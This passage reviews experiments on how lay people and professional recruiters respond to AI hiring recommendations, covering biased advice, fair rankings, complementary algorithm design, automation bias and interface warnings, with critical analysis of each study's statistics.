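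The evidence for this is weak. Taking the test first significantly changed the overall relationship between job status and race (p = 0.006), but none of the comparisons between particular groups was significant. The change was also in which race people preferred for which kind of job, and the researchers reported no significant sign that people who took the test first followed the advice less. Test scores did not predict people's choices, so if the test helped, it may have done so simply by reminding people about stereotypes. Employers would need a larger experiment designed to answer this question before relying on the test as a safeguard.

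### The tie-breaker problem

The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following the advice. Someone who can't decide between two résumés may treat a recommendation like a coin toss, and follow it only because it settles the matter. A simple model shows why this limits the experiment:

Leaning towards candidate A = m × (A's merit − B's merit) + a × (advice in favour of A)

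Here m and a are the weights a person puts on merit and on advice. The larger the total, the more likely they are to pick A. An employer would want to know a ÷ m, which is how much merit a recommendation can outweigh. But when the candidates are equally good, the merit term is zero whatever m is, so choices depend only on the advice and on chance. A recruiter who would never pass over a better candidate could therefore produce the same results as one who would interview anybody the software recommended.

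The unqualified fifth candidate could have helped to tell them apart, but the software never recommended him. If it had recommended him in some rounds, the researchers would have learned whether people follow plainly wrong advice.

The experiment shows that bias in the software carries over to the shortlist when candidates are similarly qualified. This matters because a popular vacancy may attract dozens of applicants of similar quality, and a tool that breaks every tie in favour of white men will discriminate even if it never promotes a weaker candidate. The experiment cannot show how often people would interview a worse candidate because the software favoured him. People who repeat the finding can easily lose this distinction. For example, *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, gives the 90% figure but leaves out that the candidates were equally qualified.

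To measure the trade-off, researchers would have to vary merit and advice independently. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) used a suitable format for a different purpose. Its 1,725 participants, all with hiring experience, made 22,195 choices between pairs of fictitious CVs that differed in several attributes, so they often had to give up one advantage to get another. If a recommendation were one of those attributes, researchers could estimate how many years of experience it was worth. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, another personnel-selection experiment, did include advice that was wrong on the merits, and found that explanations did not reduce the harm it caused. Lay people can evidently follow advice to a worse decision, so AI does more than break ties in at least some tasks.

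### Earlier experiments: slates, rankings and scores

Earlier crowd experiments mostly studied how software can influence a choice in other ways, by selecting, ordering, or scoring the candidates people see.

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested the make-up of the list. More than 4,900 crowd workers each read eight fictional profiles for one of 14 professions and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned names and pronouns at random, so that women made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the list. They then compared the choices with those of a process that ignored gender. If a list has N candidates, of whom K are women, and a person picks n of them, the chance of picking exactly k women is:

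C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If people pick four candidates at random from four women and four men, about 51 in 100 should pick two women and two men, and one or two should pick four women.

With balanced lists, choices came close to this pattern in most professions. Women make up 3.5% of American plumbers and 19% of software engineers, but they received 50% and 53% of the places. This suggests that shortlists for such jobs may include few women largely because there are few women among the candidates. Some preferences persisted. Women received 60% of the places for obstetrician-gynaecologists, with 16% of participants picking four women, and 58% for nannies, but only 45% for dermatologists. Many participants explained that a friend would want a female gynaecologist, which is a reason for choosing one's own doctor and may not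 apply to an employer.

Peng and colleagues report that these biases disappeared when they counted only each person's top choice, and suggest that people fall back on stereotypes as a task gets more complex. But for gynaecologists, women received 59% of top choices, almost the same as their 60% share of all four places. The result probably lost statistical significance because one choice per person provides less data than four. The profiles were equally good by design, so the tie-breaker problem applies here too. The researchers left for future work the question of how much more expertise a female software engineer would need to be chosen as often as a man.

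Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, kept the candidates fixed and changed their order. They took three sets of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire help for odd jobs. Each set had seven men and three women, with the women mostly ranked near the bottom. The 1,079 participants picked four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: moving furniture, staffing an event and shopping. Some saw the website's own ranking, some a random order, and some a "fair" ranking. An algorithm built the fair ranking from the top down, filling each position with the highest-scoring worker still available, provided that neither gender fell below or rose above its target share.

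| Women's share of first choices | Website's ranking | Random order | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| Event staffing | 16% | 22% | 29% |
| Shopping | 21% | 25% | 28% |

The fair ranking brought women's share of first choices close to their 30% share of the workers. But a random order achieved at least half of the gain in every job, which means much of the benefit came from moving women up from the bottom of the list. The effect was smaller across all four of participants' choices, where women's share rose from 23% to 28% for moving jobs.

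Unlike the résumé experiment, this one included candidates of different merit. In one set, the top-ranked men had completed hundreds of tasks and the women between 7 and 141. In another, almost nobody had completed any. Sühr and colleagues found that fair ranking helped women more when their profiles resembled the men's, as one would expect if people use rankings mainly to break ties. Averaged across the three jobs, the women's share of all four choices rose by 6.7 percentage points in the set with similar profiles and by 4.2 in the set where they had less experience. This small difference comes almost entirely from moving jobs. In shopping jobs, fair ranking helped women slightly more when they had less experience. The comparison was exploratory and the sets differed in other respects, so it is only weak evidence of how people weigh merit against ranking position.

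The researchers also swapped the workers' genders while keeping everything else the same. Under the website's ranking, three men in a list of mostly women received 17% of first choices for moving jobs, compared with 10% when those three were women. For shopping, the women received 21% and the men 16%. Participants apparently applied traditional ideas about who should do which job, even when the researchers reordered the list. Some participants wrote that they knowingly favoured one gender in one job and made up for it in another. People who do this may look unbiased on average, which is a risk in any experiment where the same person makes several choices.

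In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 German-speaking participants eight applicants for each of two technology jobs. Each applicant had a photograph, a short work history and a suitability score, which participants could change with a slider. Every applicant had an equally qualified counterpart. For half the participants, the simulated algorithm gave Turkish applicants scores 10% lower than those of their German counterparts and never included them in its final pair.

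Afterwards, 41% of the people who had seen biased scores said the algorithm had favoured Germans. So did 12% of those who had seen unbiased scores, so some of the 41% may also have been guessing. Compared with the unbiased group, people who saw biased scores made corrections about 25% larger and narrowed the gap between Turkish applicants and their German counterparts by about four points, on average. This left part of the disadvantage in place, and participants varied widely. Those who changed the scores more were no more likely to report bias. Participants may have noticed that individual scores looked wrong without seeing that the errors all hurt the same group.

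The experiment also tested selective adherence, which predicts that people with negative views of Turks will leave the biased scores alone. The evidence for this was weak. Participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people corrected scores slightly more, but only for one of the two jobs. Participants with more negative feelings were less likely to report bias, but their feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. That analysis also included the 130 people who had seen unbiased scores and had no bias to report.

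Another German experiment, reported in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, found the opposite of the résumé experiment's result. Participants often chose candidates of foreign origin without AI advice, but were less likely to choose such a candidate when the system recommended one. The researchers suspected algorithm aversion. Lay people therefore don't always follow a recommendation, so the 90% figure should not be treated as a general rate of reliance.

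### A hiring game with right answers

None of these experiments could show whether advice made hiring better. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) solved this by using invented applicants whose ability followed fixed rules. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 applicants, some good and some bad. They saw the role each applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E, while the algorithm had access to the type but not the role. All participants could consult a chart showing how role and type determined ability, and could earn a $2 bonus if a randomly selected decision was correct.

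The published figures fit a pool with five applicants of each type:

| Type | 2 Engineering applicants | 2 Sales applicants | 1 Communications applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | bad | bad |
| B and C | good | good | bad |
| D | good | good | good |
| E | good | bad | good |

A person who knows only the role should hire everyone in Engineering and Sales and reject everyone in Communications, which gives 19 correct decisions out of 25, or 76%. An algorithm that knows only the type should reject type A and hire the rest, which also gives 76%. They make different mistakes, so together they could do better than either alone, which is called complementarity.

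The obvious design, *Predictive*, has the algorithm recommend whatever it would do alone. It recommends hiring type E because three of the five type-E applicants are good. But two of those three are engineers, and the participant already knows that all engineers are good. The advice can only help with the other three type-E applicants, and just one of them is good. The *Complementary* algorithm therefore bases its advice only on non-engineers and recommends rejecting type E.

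This makes the algorithm less accurate on its own, but it can be more useful to people who override some of its advice. Someone who followed *Complementary* on every decision would get 18 right, compared with 19 for *Predictive*. Someone who always hired engineers and otherwise followed the advice would get 22 right with *Complementary* and 21 with *Predictive*.

Two more designs, *Triage* and *Complementary Triage*, make no recommendation for applicants of types B and C. For these types, role alone determines whether applicants are good or bad, since those in Sales are good and those in Communications are bad. For all other types, *Triage* gives the same advice as *Predictive*, and *Complementary Triage* gives the same advice as *Complementary*.

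All four designs are based on a general principle. If a recommendation never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, an algorithm's value is the value of the decisions people would make without a recommendation, plus the gains from decisions the advice corrects, minus the losses from decisions it makes worse. The advice adds nothing when people ignore it or would have made the same decision anyway. Designers should therefore judge each recommendation by its effect on the people whose decisions it would change, not by its accuracy across all applicants.

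The 1,083 participants were randomly assigned to one of the four algorithms or to a group without advice. The last column shows the score, calculated from the pool above, that someone would get by combining the role and the advice perfectly.

| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Participants' accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | 76% |
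| *Predictive* | reject | hire | hire | hire | 76.2% | 84% |
| *Complementary* | reject | hire | hire | reject | 81.6% | 92% |
| *Triage* | reject | – | hire | hire | 78.8% | 92% |
| *Complementary Triage* | reject | – | hire | reject | 80.1% | 96% |

With *Predictive*, people did better than people without advice but no better than the algorithm alone. The other three designs achieved complementarity. *Complementary* had the highest score, although it was not reliably higher than that of *Complementary Triage*. *Complementary Triage* had the potential to score higher, but McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that its more complicated advice was harder to use.

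Participants generally overrode advice to reject an engineer. This suggests that people do not defer to software when they have decisive information of their own and money depends on the answer. But being certain that an applicant is good is an extreme case. The game had no résumés on which one candidate was slightly better than another, so it can't show how much worse a candidate a recruiter would accept to follow a recommendation.

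The game was also much more transparent than real hiring. After passing a comprehension test, participants could see exactly how ability worked and read an explanation of their algorithm. The test and dropouts together cut the sample by about 35%. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice answered at least one question about their algorithm wrongly. The differences between algorithms were clearer among those who answered every question correctly, and mostly not significant among the rest. People who answer such questions correctly are probably more careful in general, so this does not prove that better explanations would remove the difference between the two groups.

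An employer who wanted to copy the *Complementary* design would not have a chart of the applicant pool. McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning instead from the mistakes people make without advice. Participants without advice were wrong every time they rejected a type-D applicant, so a recommendation to hire type D could only help. For type E, they were wrong in 53% of rejections and 36% of hires, which on its own favours a recommendation to hire. Recommending rejection is better, but the method does so only if the designer assumes that people are several times more likely to accept advice when they would otherwise have been wrong. The designer can't test this assumption with data on unaided decisions.

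Testing several algorithms on real users would provide some of the missing information, but combining the results is risky. The researchers built *Triage* from the recommendation that had worked best for each type of applicant. It scored almost three points below *Complementary*, though it should have scored at least as well as every other algorithm in the experiment if people responded to each recommendation independently of the others. How people respond to advice about one type of applicant probably depends on what the software recommends for the others, so employers would have to test a complete set of recommendations together.

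## Experiments with professional recruiters

Experiments with professionals have had mixed results on whether recruiters rely on software less than lay people do and catch more of its mistakes. Recruiters might do so because they have practice reading résumés, and lay people may follow a recommendation because they lack that practice. Some professionals followed software most of the time, some hardly followed it at all, and some said they distrusted an algorithm but still let its bad advice sway them.

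### A theory of effort

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people check a tool's output less as the tool gets better, so a more accurate tool can lead to worse joint decisions. The argument is based on a small mathematical model.

An applicant is either good or bad, and is good with probability p. A tool gives the applicant a score s between 0 and 1. How often each score occurs depends on the tool's precision, a:

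Good applicants: f(s) = a × s^(a − 1)

Bad applicants: f(s) = a × (1 − s)^(a − 1)

When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the tool is useless. As a grows, good applicants' scores bunch up near 1 and bad applicants' near 0. A recruiter who sees the score can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability that the applicant is good, known as the posterior:

Posterior = p × s^(a − 1) ÷ [p × s^(a − 1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a − 1)]

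The recruiter gains 1 for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. They can also examine the applicant properly, which reduces their payoff by C (between 0 and ½). The model assumes that this always reveals the truth. If the posterior is 0.9, a recruiter who accepts the applicant without checking has a 10% chance of being wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if C is less than 0.1. In general, recruiters check only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C.

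Suppose half the applicants are good and C is 0.2.

| Precision of the tool | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone is correct | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Applicants the recruiter checks | 100% | 60% | 6% |
| Joint decisions that are wrong | 0% | 4% | about 1% |

With the useless tool, the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. With the middling tool, the recruiter skips the 40% of applicants whose scores look clear enough, and is wrong about a tenth of them. With the best tool, the recruiter checks almost nobody, but the tool is so rarely wrong that the recruiter makes fewer mistakes than with the middling tool. The recruiter behaves sensibly throughout, because they value the effort saved more than they mind the mistakes, but an employer who cares only about the decisions bears the loss.

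Dell'Acqua proves that a better tool *can* make joint decisions worse, not that it will. The experiment compared tools that were 75% and 85% accurate. In the model, their joint error rates are almost the same, 4.0% and 4.1%, when the burden of effort (C) is 0.2. At 0.1, the better tool leads to more errors (1.6% against 1.0%), and at 0.3 it leads to fewer (7.1% against 9.0%). The model therefore predicts fewer errors with the weaker tool only if checking is not too burdensome, and Dell'Acqua did not measure how burdensome it was for the recruiters.

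Dell'Acqua also assumes that people who make an effort are always right. This keeps the mathematics simple, and Dell'Acqua expects the same tension to survive without it. But the assumption also leads to a second theorem, that algorithm aversion improves decisions because people who underrate a tool check more often. This holds only if people who check are more accurate than the tool. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, less often than either tool.

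### 181 recruiters and 44 applications

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform. All had at least a year's experience in the field, and they charged $40.25 an hour on average. The job advertisement described ordinary screening work for a large client, so the recruiters had reason to think they were doing a real job. Each could also earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

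The recruiters judged 44 applications for a software engineering post, one at a time, and decided whether to interview each person. They could click buttons to reveal parts of the CV. They could select any number of people, and their instructions were to consider only mathematical ability.

That instruction made it possible to score the recruiters' decisions. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international OECD survey of adult skills, which had tested thousands of people in mathematics. A decision was correct if the recruiter chose someone above a set level of ability or rejected someone below it. Few hiring experiments have such a good standard for judging decisions, though mathematical ability is much narrower than the ability to do a job.

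Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to one of four groups. One group had no AI, and one had a "perfect" tool that gave the right answer from the survey. The other two had real algorithms from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict the survey's maths scores. One of these groups used the best of those algorithms, which was right about 85% of the time. The other used a combination of two average ones, which was right about 75% of the time. The recruiters knew these figures.

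Each recruiter judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned tool, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged the remaining 32 without feedback, and Dell'Acqua analysed only those decisions. Excluding 19 people who failed an attention check left 5,184 decisions.

### The results, and a popular version of them

The figures below add each group's estimated effect to the average of the group without AI.

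| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Having AI of any quality raised the share of correct decisions by 5.9 percentage points on average, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of this gain came from the perfect tool. Recruiters with the 85% tool did 2.1 points better than recruiters without AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The experiment does not support popular accounts that say recruiters did worse with AI than without it. For example, Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with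 low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

The weaker tool's lead over the better one is also uncertain. The lead was one percentage point in correct decisions, a difference that would often arise by chance (p = 0.52). It approached or reached significance only on the second measure, which combines correctness with confidence and runs from 1 (wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (right and extremely confident). There the lead was about 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments for the recruiters' experience and early accuracy.

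Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures, so the finding did not come from searching for a scale that showed an effect. But employers act on a recruiter's decision to interview someone and have little use for the recruiter's confidence in it.

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds (50%) longer on each application than the other groups. Those with the better tool spent about as long as those with no tool, and the number of clicks did not differ significantly between groups. "Falling asleep at the wheel" is therefore a slightly odd description. It would be more accurate to say that the weaker tool made recruiters slow down, and that the extra time led to at most a small improvement.

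The rates of following advice are harder to explain. If recruiters agreed with a 75% tool on 53% of applications and were right on 75.4%, they must have rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones. For the 85% tool, the figures are 52% and 22%. Catching 95% of a tool's mistakes would be extraordinary for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, especially since they had been told that the mistakes were close calls. Perhaps the weaker tool was less accurate on these applications than its description suggested, or perhaps Dell'Acqua's measure of following was not simple agreement. Until this is resolved, the 53% figure deserves some caution.

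Dell'Acqua also attributes the results mainly to experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who said they had considerable experience, the weaker tool raised accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 among the rest. The perfect tool helped experienced recruiters less (10.9 points, compared with 16.8), apparently because they overrode it more. This would be consistent with experts continuing to think for themselves, but the subgroup estimates are imprecise, and the differences could be due to chance. The evidence for learning is also weak. Dell'Acqua writes in the summary that recruiters with the weaker tool learned to work with it and improved, but the tool's effect on accuracy was nearly the same in the first and second halves of the scored applications.

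### Collins's objections

Collins compares the recruiters' accuracy with what the tools would have achieved alone. The weaker tool would have been right about 75% of the time, and recruiters using it were right 75.4% of the time. The better tool would have been right about 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only 74.4% of the time. On these numbers, the recruiters intervened too much. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

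Even recruiters with the perfect tool, who had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, rejected 15% of its recommendations. None of the groups achieved complementarity. These findings may not extend to hiring in general, because the target was a maths score and the engineers had built their algorithms to predict that score. A recruiter filling a real vacancy usually cares about several things that nobody has measured, and may have learned some of them from a phone call.

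The second objection is that the descriptions of the two tools differed in several ways at once, so nobody can tell which difference affected the recruiters. Recruiters read that the better tool was 85% accurate, had been performing "very well", had made "a few mistakes" and had left the client "very pleased". They read that the weaker tool was 75% accurate, had been performing "well", had made "some mistakes" and had left the client "pleased". Collins suspects that the accuracy figures had no effect and that the adjectives might have had one.

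The recruiters got some direct experience of their tools in the eight practice rounds. But in eight rounds the better tool would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the weaker one 2, and few people would notice the difference. Much of what the recruiters believed about their tools' accuracy therefore probably came from the descriptions.

Collins proposes giving people the better tool with the weaker tool's description. If they then slowed down and checked more, an employer could get the extra attention without buying worse software. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would disappear if the experiment were repeated, but that the difference in time would be more likely to remain. That seems right, since the evidence for the difference in time is much stronger.

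### A hiring test built on sums

Dell'Acqua's tools differed in accuracy, while those that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) compared in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* differed in fairness. Their experiment, conducted for the European Commission, was much larger, with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy. The 706 who worked in human resources made hiring decisions, and the rest, who worked in banking, decided whom to lend to.

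The applicants were 528 members of the public who, in February 2023, spent five minutes adding up sets of four single-digit numbers, such as 2 + 4 + 3 + 7. Economists call this a real-effort task, because participants do actual work and some do more than others. Applicants got 61 sums right on average, with a range of 18 to 120. They also answered questions about their motivation and confidence, and the researchers turned the answers into an "interview score".

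The researchers then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, to predict who would be in the top 30%. The "generic" model used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic model was 91% accurate and the fair one 85%, but the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test them on, so both figures may be too high.

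Before seeing any applicants, the professionals said how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of person they preferred. They then saw their answers in a table. Those getting AI advice also saw the software's preferences in the same format, with a plain explanation of what it did. People with the generic model read that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, while those with the fair model read that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate.

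Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The screen showed six characteristics for each applicant, the software's grade for each characteristic, and an overall grade. In most pairs, the applicants differed in either gender or nationality.

The HR professionals' pay depended partly on whom they hired. For each hire, they received four points for every sum the applicant had got right, minus a 100-point wage that went to the applicant. A hundred points were worth €4.30, and the HR professionals earned about €6 this way, on top of their fee for taking part.

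### Advice that hardly registered

Across hiring and lending, the professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the software's recommendation was strongest. Choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched the recommendation 50% of the time. After adjusting for the applicants' characteristics, the researchers found that the recommendations had a small but detectable effect.

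The HR professionals earned less by ignoring the advice. With the generic model, the applicants they hired had solved 59.9 sums on average, while the recommended ones had solved 64.8. At the experiment's rates, following every recommendation would have earned them about 84 cents more with the generic model and about 22 cents more with the fair model. The applicants they chose without AI were no better at sums than a random selection.

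In their 2024 conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. The term fits, but some participants may also have been clicking without much thought, which would pull any rate of agreement towards 50%. Careless clicking can't be the whole explanation, because participants' choices matched the preferences they had stated beforehand.

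The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which surprised the researchers. The professionals also rated the two models as equally fair, even though they had read which kind they were using. How much people said they had relied on the software was unrelated to how often they had followed it.

### Effects on women and Italians

Even so, the software changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men, although HR staff had said beforehand that they preferred men on average. Here too, stated attitudes were a poor guide to behaviour. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, which gave men better grades, choices shifted further towards men.

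The published accounts agree on the direction of the shift but differ on its size. The conference paper says that the bias against men turned into a bias against women. The full report's summary says the same, but its detailed analysis says only that the bias against men shrank overall and reversed among male professionals.

The generic model also favoured Germans, and professionals who used it chose fewer Italians. The fair model had no clear effect on the nationality of the candidates chosen. German professionals who used the fair model still favoured Germans, although it ignored nationality.

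The advice had little influence, but it could still change these results because the generic model's errors mostly favoured men. Over thousands of choices, a small push in that direction adds up to a visible difference between groups, even though most individual decisions stay the same.

The experiment also tested an idea from the economist T. A. Khan, that even fair software could help prejudiced people discriminate by removing errors that sometimes protect the people they are prejudiced against. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer will hire the woman only if she is better by at least 2. Accurate software shows that the gap is 1, so the employer hires the man. Without software, the employer has to guess and might overestimate the gap at 3 and hire her.

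Gaudeul and colleagues found that people's stated preferences for one gender or nationality influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. This counts against selective adherence, at least in its simplest form. But the professionals barely used the software, so it could not have increased their discrimination much. The test would be more convincing in a group that followed the advice.

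The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's public summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The claim that oversight is insufficient is well supported, since the generic model's bias did reach the final choices. However, the bias must have been much weaker than if the software had decided alone, because people ignored most of its recommendations, good and bad. For the same reason, an employer who had bought the software for its accuracy would have benefited very little.

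### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each, and seven of them later joined group workshops. The group was small and self-selected, but their comments suggest some reasons for the low reliance.

The participants liked AI in general. They were happy to let it process data, more hesitant about letting it guide decisions, and most doubtful about its judgement of soft qualities, such as how well someone had interviewed. Many thought the software added up characteristics one by one, whereas they themselves could see how age, education and income fitted together in a particular person. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that this impression was partly false and came from their own display. The random forest combined characteristics in complicated ways, but the screen presented its reasoning as a separate grade for each.

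Some recruiters wanted more information about the applicants, such as a full résumé. Others wanted to know how the software's recommendations had turned out, and said they would rely on it more if they saw it succeed. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule it.

The interviewees tended to defer to their employers on discrimination, and several would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it reflected company policy. No employer had endorsed the software in the experiment, so the results may understate how closely the same people would follow a tool that their own company had bought and told them to use.

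### Bad advice from a person and from an algorithm

A French experiment compared software with a human adviser. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 professionals involved in recruitment to compare two applicants for a job as an HR manager. One applicant matched the job description exactly, while the other was clearly less suitable on paper, differing in work experience, education, languages and management skills.

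Some participants received no advice. Others saw a recommendation for either the better or the worse applicant, which came from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm by a fictional start-up called HR Predict. The study is one of the few hiring experiments with professionals in which some of the advice was wrong.

The participants trusted the human expert more, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. But their choices went the other way:

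| Advice | Ranked the weaker applicant first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Human expert backs the weaker applicant | 40.0% |
| Algorithm backs the weaker applicant | 55.4% |

Wrong advice from the expert had no clear effect, while wrong advice from the algorithm led roughly one participant in five to change which applicant they preferred. Without advice, participants rated the better applicant about half a point out of ten higher than the other, but with wrong advice from the algorithm, they rated the better applicant slightly lower. Correct advice from either source made no significant difference, so the algorithm in this experiment could do harm but offered little benefit.

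Automation bias is one explanation, but Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are cautious about claiming it. Over a third of participants preferred the weaker applicant without any prompting, so the right answer can't have been obvious to everyone. Participants may also have read both résumés carefully and concluded, perhaps mistakenly, that the algorithm had noticed something they had missed.

The format of the advice may also have mattered. The expert's opinion appeared as excerpts from a phone conversation, while the algorithm ranked the applicants by how closely they matched the job. A match rate looks more exact than a spoken remark. To separate the effect of the source from that of the format, the researchers would have needed a human expert who gave match rates or an algorithm that wrote in sentences.

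In an exploratory analysis, participants with more recruiting experience were somewhat more likely to follow the algorithm's bad advice, though the result was borderline. Dell'Acqua found weak evidence of the opposite, that experienced recruiters override software more. Neither result is strong enough to settle whether experience protects recruiters from following bad advice.

### From 90% to 55%

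In the Washington résumé experiment, lay participants given severely biased advice favoured the recommended group in their shortlists about 90% of the time. Professionals in the Commission's experiment chose the recommended applicant about 55% of the time. The two experiments differed in nearly every respect, so this gap doesn't establish that professionals resist software more than amateurs do.

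They also measured different things, so each rate needs a comparison with choices made without advice.

| Experiment and choice counted | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: shortlist has a white majority (high-status jobs, only white men recommended) | 49% | 90% |
| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux: weaker applicant ranked first (algorithm backs the weaker applicant) | 36% | 55% |
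| Dell'Acqua: decision matches the perfect tool | 72% | 85% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues: recommended applicant chosen (strongest recommendations) | 50% (chance) | 55% |

The French professionals and the Commission's professionals both ended up at 55%, but the advice had moved the French group by about 20 points and the Commission's group by about 5. The Washington figure is for whole shortlists, and each recommended man's own chance of an interview rose by only about 20 points. That is still a much larger effect than the Commission found, and there are several possible reasons for the difference.

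Differences between the candidates probably explain part of the gap. The qualified men in Washington were equally good, but the Commission's applicants differed in education, income, age and interview score, and the professionals had views on all of these. Someone who strongly prefers an applicant with a master's degree has a reason to overrule the software. These differences can't explain the whole gap, because the French résumés were also unequal and the algorithm still had a considerable effect. None of these experiments varied only the difference in quality between candidates.

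**Disclosure.** The Washington participants had no warning that the advice might be biased, while the Commission told its professionals how the software treated gender and nationality. In the Commission's study, people who read that their software could lead them to discriminate followed its advice as often as people who read that theirs would prevent discrimination, so the warning itself probably wasn't what made them reluctant to follow the advice. But both groups had just read about discrimination, which may have made all of them wary. Testing this would have required a third group that received advice with no mention of discrimination.

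**Incentives.** The Washington participants earned a flat fee, while the Commission's professionals earned more if they chose well. Paying for results should encourage people to follow software that is better than they are, which makes the low figure more puzzling, but the professionals had little way of knowing that the software was better. The published account of their instructions includes no accuracy figure, and they did not learn how their choices had turned out. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the tool more. They had a larger bonus, a stated accuracy, practice rounds with feedback and a client who was pleased with the tool. Any of these differences could explain this, but no experiment here tested them separately.

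In Washington, race showed only through names and club memberships in full résumés, whereas the Commission's experiment listed gender and nationality in labelled rows of a short table. The Commission's two applicants, described in six rows, were easy to compare without help, but Washington's participants had four minutes to read five résumés, which makes a recommendation welcome. The Commission's professionals had also committed to a set of preferences before they saw any advice, and could see where the software disagreed with them. This seems as plausible a cause as any, but again nobody has isolated it.

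**Expertise.** The interviews suggest that many professionals have more confidence in their own judgement than lay people do. But recruiting experience made little difference in the Washington experiment, and the French professionals followed bad advice despite having plenty of experience. Expertise was also of little use in the Commission's task, since knowing how to hire people doesn't help anyone predict who will be quick at arithmetic. To measure the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give lay people and recruiters the same candidates, advice and pay, and none of these experiments did. The Washington result therefore can't yet be dismissed on the grounds that its participants were amateurs.

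## Experiments that change the interface: explanations, warnings and rankings

Some researchers have kept the task the same and changed only the screen or the instructions to find out which features affect users' reliance on the AI. Employers could make most of these changes cheaply, so it matters whether they work.

### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people at the University of Graz to imagine they were HR professionals. Nine in ten were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and only ten people had any HR experience. They used a dashboard to fill two jobs, head of a marketing department and manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to pick five of ten applicants. An overview page showed the dashboard's rating of each applicant's suitability. Participants could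 click through to pages about each applicant's education, abilities and personality, and from there to a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

The researchers simulated the AI and planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages.

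All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was therefore essential to check the assessments. Another group read that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic description | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
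|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chat transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct picks out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct picks out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Self-rated quality of decisions, 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

On the measures where the error warning had a clear effect, it increased checking by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or on correct picks.

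The evidence for the warning is weaker than it first appears. Kupfer and colleagues measured time, clicks and pages visited for three kinds of page in two tasks, which gives 18 comparisons between the warned group and the basic group. Only four showed a significant difference, and three of those all measured use of the chat transcripts in the second task. But the warned group's average was higher in 16 of the 18. The two exceptions were time spent on the applicants' main pages, so the warning may partly have changed where people looked.

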